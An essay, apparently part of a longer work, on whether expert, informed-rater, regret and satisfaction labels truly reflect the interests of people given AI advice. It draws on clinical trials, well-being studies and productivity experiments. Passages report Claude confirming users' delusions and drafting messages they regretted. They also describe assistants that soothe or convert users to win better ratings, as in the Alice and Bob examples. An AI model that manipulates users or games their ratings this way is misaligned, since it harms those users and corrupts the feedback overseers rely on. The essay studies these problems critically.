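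The likeliest cause is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are sicker or harder to treat, the group with more of those patients will have more failures whatever the tool does. Here is an invented example in which the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both of two clinics:

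| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Total | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool helps at each clinic but looks harmful in the combined totals, because half of the tool group attended the clinic with sicker patients, compared with only a quarter of the other group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

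Adjusting for the officer can also change the estimate. In the raw count, one officer with many failures raises the group's rate. The statistical model allows for officers whose rates are unusually high for reasons unrelated to the tool, so that officer has less influence on the estimate.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes closer to comparing like with like. But the trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, especially if the clinic had few failures.

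### Better plans without a clear gain for patients

The tool had looked more successful in an earlier study. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, examined 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. Half of the clinicians at each clinic had AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones involved the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when the clinician had AI Consult.

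Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians agreed poorly about which visits contained errors (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). But random disagreement like this tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

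In both studies, experts saw an improvement that patients' outcomes did not confirm. One possible explanation is that the experts' labels miss what matters to patients. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, while about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Most of what physicians call errors evidently causes no trouble that shows within two weeks. Some may be departures from guidelines that make no difference to a patient who would recover anyway. Others may matter in ways that follow-up doesn't capture. For example, an unnecessary antibiotic costs money and encourages resistant bacteria even if the patient feels fine.

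Alternatively, treatment failure may have been too rare, and two weeks too short, for the benefit to appear. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard an unusual sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and follow-up would have recorded a success.

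Treating high blood pressure is a more common example of care whose benefit takes years to appear, but the trial gives less support to the idea of a delayed benefit here. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the tool would bring a later benefit by catching more cases.

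The third explanation is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Physicians in both studies read the officer's notes but did not watch the visit, and the tool let officers copy its suggestions into those notes. An officer who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer appears to have made an error. A reminder to write it down removes the apparent error without changing anything for the patient. Korom and colleagues found the largest reduction, 32%, in history-taking errors, where the physicians' judgement probably depends most on how complete the notes are.

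Some evidence suggests that care also changed. Agweyu and colleagues found that patients whose officers had the tool each spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics after adjustment, a difference that better note-taking alone would not produce. But among the 315 patients with a high fever whose treatment they examined, correct use of antibiotics was no more common with the tool (42%) than without it (46%).

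The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after Korom and colleagues' study period ended, at many of the same clinics, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably just spent weeks using it. Clinicians who used it had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Penda had also coached clinicians during the earlier study and shown them how they ranked against colleagues, whereas officers in the trial received no extra incentives. When the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, it judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers had followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases.

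All three explanations are probably partly true. Because treatment failure is rare, the trial could have missed a benefit, but that isn't evidence that there was one. A further study could separate better care from better records by recording a sample of visits, with patients' consent, and having one panel of physicians judge the recordings and another judge the notes. If the tool's advantage were smaller when physicians judged the recordings, part of the gain would be in the records rather than the care.

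### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the failure rates p₁ and p₂ that the researcher wants to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

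| Fall in the failure rate | People per group, before clustering |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 |

Clustering raises these sample sizes. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 of them carry less information than 90 patients of different officers. The correction for this is the same one that reduced nine AI judges to 2.2 independent votes. With 90 patients per officer, a correlation of only 0.0056 between their results multiplies the required sample size by 1.5, the factor Agweyu and colleagues assumed. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would then take about 26,000 people per group.

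Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With about 4,700 patients per group and the same allowance for clustering, the trial had only about a 22% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%.

Korom and colleagues' physicians counted 13% fewer treatment errors. If treatment failures fell in the same proportion, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take 46,200 people per group before allowing for clustering, or roughly 139,000 in total after. Bilal Mateen, another co-author of the trial, gave NPR the same figure for the number of people a trial would need. The outcomes therefore don't contradict the experts' ratings. The trial was too small to confirm or refute a benefit of the size the ratings suggest, though it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

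A test of labels must also detect a diluted effect, because ordinary and informed raters usually agree. Suppose a researcher trains one assistant on ordinary labels and another on informed-rater labels, then follows the users of both. About 9% of the MultiPref pairs that Jha analysed were discordant. If the assistants' advice differs in only 9% of conversations, a difference of one percentage point in those conversations becomes 0.09 points overall. The number of people needed grows with the square of this dilution, so the trial would need more than 100 times as many as one that enrolled only users whose question had produced a discordant pair. The smaller trial is also easier to justify ethically, because informed people disagree with ordinary raters about those pairs and nobody yet knows which response is better.

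Researchers also need fewer users if they measure something that varies in everyone, such as mood or income, instead of waiting for a rare event. Such a measure is useful only if it reflects what the advice was supposed to improve.

### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured well-being in a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

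By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the comparison group, whose conversations about hobbies also produced suggestions. The researchers combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than those who had discussed hobbies. At follow-up the gap was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04, so the advice had produced no detectable lasting gain over a chat about hobbies.

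This result is more informative than the lack of a clear difference in the AI Consult trial, because its interval is narrow. People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, and the interval excludes an overall advantage of even half that size.

The researchers assigned conversations at random, but each participant chose whether to act on the advice, so only the comparison between the assigned groups shows what the advice caused. The figure of 0.11 may reflect self-selection, in which people sort themselves into groups that already differ. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better, whatever the advice. In the hobby group, people who followed suggestions also improved more than people who didn't, by 0.17.

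The study also had licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of advice for harm, and the researchers trained a small model on their grades. This model checked every message before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any message it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged that 0.09% of all the messages GPT-4o produced were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

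The low rate of harm is compatible with the absence of benefit, because advice such as "Try writing down your priorities" passes any check for harm and may still leave the user where they were. A developer therefore can't treat expert labels for safety as labels for usefulness. The filter also prevented any test of the experts' grades against outcomes, because users never received the messages the experts would have rejected. To validate a label, a researcher has to give some users the lower-rated response, which is acceptable for advice on a cover letter but not for advice that experts think could injure someone.

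The well-being score may have been too broad. A person who asks how to prepare for an interview wants the job, and a 20-minute conversation might improve their chances without changing their answers to a questionnaire about anxiety. The researchers also compared two kinds of conversation with the same model, so the trial can't show whether the advice was better or worse than what a friend would have given.

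In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. They asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare the most popular replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters preferred the AI replies, and by a wider margin when asked which would do the most good in the long run. This doesn't conflict with the result from Luettgau and colleagues, since advice can be better than a Reddit comment and still do no more for someone's well-being than a chat about hobbies. But the study didn't check whether the raters' forecasts of long-run benefit came true, so it leaves open how good experts are at making them.

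### Ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested experts' forecasts in their own field, research on language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored research ideas from human specialists and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. They chose topics they knew but were assigned ideas at random. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper about the results, which other reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

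| Effectiveness, from 1 to 10 | Expected, before the work | Judged from the results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| 19 human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The forecasts for human ideas were about right on average, but those for AI ideas were nearly two points too high. In the error model, the experts' bias depended on whether a human or an AI wrote the idea. A developer can't remove this bias by subtracting the same amount from every score, and training on the scores would reward whatever made the AI ideas look more promising than they were.

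The reviewers' comments suggest what went wrong. Before the work, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and judged how exciting that success would be. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but admitted that they might not. Reviewers of the finished projects looked at whether the method beat simpler ones, how much computing it needed and whether the tests were sound. The researchers who carried out the ideas also replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six AI projects, but excluding those projects did not change the result.

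A rater of advice can make the same mistake by assuming the plan will work. "Ask your manager for a four-day week" sounds excellent if the rater imagines the manager agreeing. Raters might make this error less often if they were asked to estimate how likely the plan is to work separately from how good it would be if it did.

After researchers had carried out the ideas, human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on every measure, but this reversal is much less certain than the fall in the AI scores. Most of the differences are statistically significant if we treat all 181 reviews as independent. But four or five reviewers read each project, so the same luck and the same researcher's skill affected all of their reviews. If we use one average score per project instead, none of the differences is significant.

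Two features of the study limit what it shows about outcomes. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. If disappointing results made some of them more likely to quit, the weakest projects are missing. The final scores are also still informed-rater labels. The experts who gave them had seen a real result, but their scores could reflect the same tastes in the field as the original scores. The measured improvement over existing methods would have been a more independent criterion.

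### Who joins and who comes back

Some effects of AI advice may appear only after weeks of use, so researchers studying them have to follow people for longer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group.

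Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not with everyone who uses AI. The researchers recruited only people willing to abstain for $40 a week. Someone who relies on an assistant for their job or because of a disability might refuse that offer, and might also suffer most from losing it.

Attrition, the loss of participants before the study ends, can then make the randomised groups less comparable. In this trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the abstention period, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Payment may explain the gap, because the bonus for full compliance was $80 in the two-week group and less than $6 in the one-day group. If the additional dropouts from the one-day group were its least lonely members, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and abstaining would seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no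 effect.

By a rough calculation, about 14% of those who finished in the two-week group would have dropped out if they had been in the other group. For dropout to produce a false effect of 0.10 standard deviations, these people would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the rest, beyond any difference at the start. That is possible but would be a large gap. The researchers also repeated the analysis with weights that adjust for who dropped out and got similar results.

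The problem is much worse in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. A year later, 439 (37%) completed a second survey. Most of the others had left the recruitment platform, so the researchers could not contact them. People who had used the chatbots intensively or had reported higher well-being at the start were less likely to return.

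Losing people in this way can change the average rating even when no one's rating changes. Suppose 500 users rate their lives at 6 out of 7, another 500 rate theirs at 4, and all of them would give the same rating a year later. If 30% of the first group and 45% of the second return, the average falls from 5.0 to 4.8. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who left, which can't be confirmed without their answers.

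The study also had no randomised comparison group. Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up intensive use had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Chatting may have replaced time with friends, or people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to the chatbot. The researchers can't rule out the second explanation because they measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with well-being.

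### Which outcomes to count

In the abstention trial, giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness and increased the number of people participants met in person, but had no significant effect on their emotional state or on broader measures of well-being. A researcher who measured only mood would have concluded that the assistants made no difference.

Measuring many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. If advice has no effect and a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers should therefore name the main outcomes before they see the data, as Zhao and colleagues did for loneliness and emotional state, and correct for the number of other outcomes they test. Asking users at the start what they hope to achieve would help researchers choose outcomes that matter to users. Users' later opinions of the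 advice are a separate criterion, with their own biases.

Users might not think to mention loneliness. Only about 3% of the conversation topics Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking an assistant. An expert labelling the assistant's recipe would rightly call it good, and so would the user. The harm, if there is any, comes from hundreds of good responses that each replace a short conversation with someone else. Following up on single responses would miss it too, so researchers who want to measure it have to assign people to different assistants, or to none, for weeks at a time.

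## Later satisfaction and regret

Researchers can ask users, some time after they acted on the advice, whether they are glad they did. In answering, users can consider how much an outcome such as a lower fever or a higher salary mattered to them, along with things that no outcome measure included. In a randomised trial of discordant pairs, less regret among users who received the informed raters' choice would be some evidence that the informed-rater labels are bias-corrected. But people can regret good decisions or stay happy with bad ones, and advice can change what they want.

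### Satisfaction, regret and endorsement

Suppose a man with severe back pain has already tried a year of exercises and asks an assistant about an operation. The assistant accurately explains that the operation relieves the pain in 92% of patients and leaves the other 8% with no relief and a permanently numb foot. He has the operation and ends up among the 8%.

| Judgement | Question | His answer |
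|---|---|---|
| Later satisfaction | Are you content with how things are now? | No |
| Regret about the outcome | Do you wish it had turned out differently? | Yes |
| Regret about the decision | Given what you knew, was it a mistake to have the operation? | No |
| Endorsement on reflection | Having thought about the alternatives and how the assistant advised you, do you stand by following its advice? | Yes |

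The advice was sound, but a researcher who asked only the first two questions would count it as a failure. The researcher could just as easily count bad advice as a success. Someone who puts their savings into a single stock on an assistant's suggestion and doubles their money will be satisfied and regret nothing.

Connolly and Reb, in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, also distinguish regret about the process that led to a choice. The man might learn a year later that the assistant had left out a safer operation. His decision was still sensible given what he knew, but he would no longer endorse the advice. Endorsement on reflection is the most relevant of the four answers for checking a label, because only it concerns the advice itself. It is also the hardest to obtain, since the user has to find out about alternatives the assistant may never have mentioned.

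### How researchers measure regret

Medical researchers often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients rate how much they agree with five statements: that it was the right decision, that they regret the choice, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Each answer scores from 0 (no regret) to 100 in steps of 25, and the patient's score is the average of the five. The scale has no standard cut-off, but according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat a score above 25 as an important level of regret.

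The man with the numb foot might agree that the decision was right, that it was wise and that he would make it again, and he might disagree that he regrets it. Each of those four answers scores 25. He might also strongly agree that the choice did him a lot of harm, which scores 100. His average would then be 40, so he would count as having important regret about a decision he stands by. A researcher who wants to judge advice should therefore report the harm item separately.

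Most patients score near the bottom of the scale. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, 43% had no regret, 45% scored between 5 and 25, and 12% scored 30 or more. If two responses both lead to decisions that nearly everyone accepts afterwards, the scale will seldom show which response was better.

Researchers can also count actions that suggest regret, such as returning a purchase, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiment. In a real shop, a return takes the customer time and effort, so it is stronger evidence of regret than a complaint. But returns mostly reveal large mistakes about things that are easy to send back. Someone who overpaid by $6 won't spend an hour at the post office to undo it, and decisions such as having an operation or resigning from a job can't be reversed with a return.

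A delayed survey can cover any kind of advice, and researchers can ask about the outcome, the decision and the advice in separate questions. They have to choose how long to wait. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of choices about preserving fertility before cancer treatment, describes proposals to distinguish immediate from delayed regret because regret can change over time.

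### Regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, looked for signs of regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They were studying disempowerment, which they define as a person ending up with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mainly rated disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these results.

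They took 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on beliefs, value judgements and actions. For example, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because two people choosing at random from the four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time. The ratings therefore suit broad comparisons better than exact rates.

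Severe potential was rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were more common in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 other conversations in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The baseline is the share of thumbs up across all of these. The researchers also looked for signs that the disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief.

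| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The first column of results is a reason to be cautious about ordinary labels, because users favoured conversations that could leave them worse off. It doesn't prove that users approved because of the risky behaviour. People in distress may have more of these conversations and also be more grateful for any reply, and nobody asked the same users to rate a more careful response. The ratings in the last column are low partly because one sign used to identify a distorted action was the user saying that they regretted it.

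The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the responses that the model scored highest didn't much change how often the assistant did this, so the model's scores neither reproduced users' preference for such responses nor corrected for it.

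### Why a lack of regret is weak evidence

In two groups of about 50 cases each, users reacted very differently to bad advice. In the first group, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In the second, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for instance that the police were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept believing and expressed no regret.

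The difference probably comes from what each group could observe. Someone who sends a cold message to their sister soon gets her reply, and can see that the words don't sound like their own. Someone who believes that their friends are spying on them can treat the loss of those friends as further proof. People regret following advice only if they realise that something else would have been better, and a false belief can prevent them from realising it. A lack of regret is therefore evidence of good advice only where users would have noticed bad advice.

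Counting regrets can even rank two assistants in the wrong order. Suppose two assistants each mislead 100 users about a rare disease. The first keeps confirming the mistake, and only 5 users discover it. The second corrects itself a week later, and 80 users regret having believed it. The first assistant looks far better by this count, although only the second corrected its mistake.

Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and most people who regret sending a message have no reason to go back and tell the assistant. The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and they regard both figures as lower limits.

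Undercounting may affect some assistants more than others, which would make it a bigger problem. Suppose 200 users of one assistant and 300 users of another regret a message it wrote for them. If 10% of the first group return to the conversation to say so, and 5% of the second, the researcher will count 20 complaints about the first assistant and 15 about the second. Contacting a random sample of users, whether or not they came back, avoids this error but doesn't help with people who still believe what the assistant told them.

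### Judging a decision by its result

Users who do notice a bad result may blame the wrong thing. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. He had the operation, which succeeded in one version of the case and killed him in the other. The students knew the odds in both versions, so the result gave them no further evidence about whether the decision had been good.

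Across all the cases, decisions that turned out well still scored 0.70 points higher on average. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version.

| Who decided to operate | 1988: success, failure | 2023: success, failure |
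|---|---|---|
| The physician | 0.85, −0.05 | 1.81, 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.00, 0.75 | 1.76, 0.90 |

The bias appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count, so telling raters to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Most participants in 2023 thought outcomes should count.

Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. First, the person judging the decision may not know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is a reason to suspect bad reasoning. Second, there may be many similar decisions, whose results together show the true odds. One patient's bad result is weak evidence that an assistant's advice was wrong. But if the assistant tells 500 people that an operation fails 8% of the time, and it fails for 150 of them, the advice was probably wrong.

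This matters for any rater who sees how advice turned out, including one who gives a hindsight-simulated label. In the 2023 figures, a failure lowers the rating of the physician's decision by 1.36 points. The average rating falls by only 0.11 if raters see failures as often as they really occur, 8% of the time, but by 0.68 if a simulator produces them half the time, perhaps because failures make better stories. Training will then push the assistant towards timid advice. A developer can reduce this risk by simulating several consequences for each response and checking that bad ones are about as common as they are in reality.

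### What people remember

A delayed survey also depends on memory. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely neglect how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an early experiment in which volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

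A user might likewise remember a confusing hour with an assistant fondly because it ended with a kind message. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, however, cites evidence that the rule's influence fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, as people come to rely on general knowledge about what happened instead of details. The same review of evidence found the rule weaker for ordinary experiences than for painful ones. Waiting two months may therefore remove some of the distortion from a pleasant ending.

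Other distortions can last longer. In a typical experiment on choice-supportive memory, people choose between two options that each have good and bad features, and later try to recall which option had which feature. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* reports that every study that tested for a bias in these mix-ups found one favouring the chosen option, mostly because people credited it with good features it didn't have. A user who followed an assistant's advice to take a job with a long commute may later remember the commute as a drawback of the job they turned down.

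If people remember their own choices too favourably, comparing two randomly assigned groups removes much of the problem, because both groups will do so. But this bias also pushes reported regret in both groups towards zero, where a difference is harder to detect. Users would rely less on memory if they wrote down their reasons and expectations when they decided and were shown these notes before the survey.

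### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Satisfaction and regret both involve a comparison with how things would have gone without the advice, which the person never saw. People can get this comparison wrong even when the experience is recent and they are comparing something as simple as time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one.

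Programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they estimated that AI had shortened their work by 20%, so a satisfaction survey would have shown a clear success.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment that August with newer ones. Ten of the original programmers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits about 4% faster, although both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the programmers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. So the belief that AI saves time has probably become true. But the programmers also held it when it was false, so nobody could have detected the change from their opinions.

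The size of such estimates remains doubtful. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported a threefold speed-up. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work. There may also be problems that users don't notice. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while code review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

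People may still be able to rank experiences correctly when they exaggerate the benefits. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second experiment and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This ability would help in testing labels, which requires only the order of two responses. Users who overrate both responses by the same amount will still rank them correctly, but their ranking can be wrong if one response is better at making people feel helped.

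One programmer told METR that working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Using the tools had changed what the programmer found tolerable, and therefore the standard by which they would judge the tools.

### When advice changes the person who judges it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more troubling example. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better, even if she later asks for fast food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries leads to higher satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. It soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. Her memory is accurate, but she no longer wants what she wanted at the start.

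AI training usually treats a person's reward function, or what they want, as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, partly in response to the system. The same behaviour can then have several scores, depending on which version of the person does the scoring. In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now values a day of this at −100, and Bob the believer values it at +100. If a day without it counts as 0, three days of conspiracy theories score as follows:

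| Whose values count | Total for three days |
|---|---|
| Bob's values beforehand | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's values on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's values afterwards | +300 |

Under the last method, the assistant gains by converting Bob even if it has only one day. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles this method, because raters judge a response after it may have swayed them. Surveys of later satisfaction and regret resemble it even more.

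Waiting longer before asking users for a rating helps detect some kinds of harmful influence. A user who clicks on misleading headlines soon becomes disillusioned with the service, so a later rating will reveal the harm. Bob's later rating won't, because the influence changed the standard he rates by. Similarly, some of Sharma and colleagues' users regretted the messages they had sent, while others kept their false beliefs.

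Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. A randomised comparison group that received no advice would show how much the advice changed people's priorities, but not whether the change was good for them.

### Which version of the person to ask

One reply is to judge advice by the values the person held before receiving it. A researcher would record what Alice hopes to achieve before she talks to the assistant, and later check the result against that record. By this standard, soothing her was a failure. But the standard also counts against changes that people have reason to welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that followed his initial values would encourage those patterns. Similarly,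 if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a chatbot that followed his initial values would help him remain one.

Early values can be a poor guide even when nothing is wrong with them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his early ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy, after he has given up that goal.

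The researcher could instead require that the user endorse the assistant both before and after using it. Suppose Alice would rate having no assistant at 5 out of 10 at both times. Beforehand, she rates an assistant that holds her to her diet at 8 and one that soothes her at 2. After a year on the diet, she rates the first assistant at 6. It passes because she rated it above 5 both times, while the soothing assistant fails on her first rating, however happy it would have made her.

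Carroll and colleagues' version of this rule is stricter. Every version of the person that the assistant could bring about must find its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. That includes the Alice who would have emerged from a year of soothing, and she might rate being held to a diet at 3. Neither assistant would then pass, and the only acceptable policy would be to leave Alice alone. The stricter rule protects people from manipulation, but in many settings it would also forbid most teaching and therapy. The weaker rule is probably more useful for testing labels, because it relies only on ratings from people whom a researcher can interview. For many pairs of responses, though, it still won't determine which is better.

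A third approach is to ask whether the person approves of how they changed. Alice might be glad to worry less about food because a blood test came back normal, but object to worrying less because a chatbot had learned that soothing people is rewarded. She is equally calm in both cases, so asking whether she is satisfied can't distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues' model can express preferences about how a person changes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score the change from one set of values to another.

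A researcher could ask users beforehand which ways of changing their mind they would accept, such as new evidence, encouragement or flattery. Afterwards, the researcher would explain how the assistant had persuaded them and ask whether they still approve. This comes close to theories that define a person's good as what they would want if fully informed. The weakness of the later answer is that someone who has come to trust an assistant completely may approve of whatever it did. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study told Claude that it knew better than they did.

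The earlier answer avoids that problem, but people can't always foresee which changes they will value. Charlie might refuse in advance to let a chatbot question his low opinion of himself, and be grateful a year later that it did. The researcher then has to decide whether questioning him was a legitimate way to change his mind, and can't settle that by asking Charlie again.

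## What each criterion assumes about a person's interests

The chatbot has already influenced how Charlie will answer, so a researcher needs some independent view of what is good for him. The other criteria need one too, though it is less obvious there. The argument has four steps:

1. A label is bias-corrected only relative to the user's real interests.
2. What those interests are depends on which theory of well-being is right.
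3. Each criterion measures something that matters under some theories and not under others.
4. So anyone who calls a label bias-corrected because of one criterion has assumed a theory of well-being.

The first step is true by definition. The others hold better for some users than for others, and three cases show the range:

- A patient with a headache asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. One response says eight, which is the usual limit, and the other says twelve.
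- An engineer asks whether to keep her secure job at a water company or join a start-up that might make her rich or might fold within a year. One response favours staying and the other favours leaving.
- A widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot that admires whatever he says. His daughter shows him that it praises everyone and would have praised the opposite opinion just as warmly. He believes her and still prefers it to a more candid chatbot.

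Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. A person's good may consist in how their life feels, in getting what they want, or in having certain things that are good for people whether they want them or not.

### How life feels

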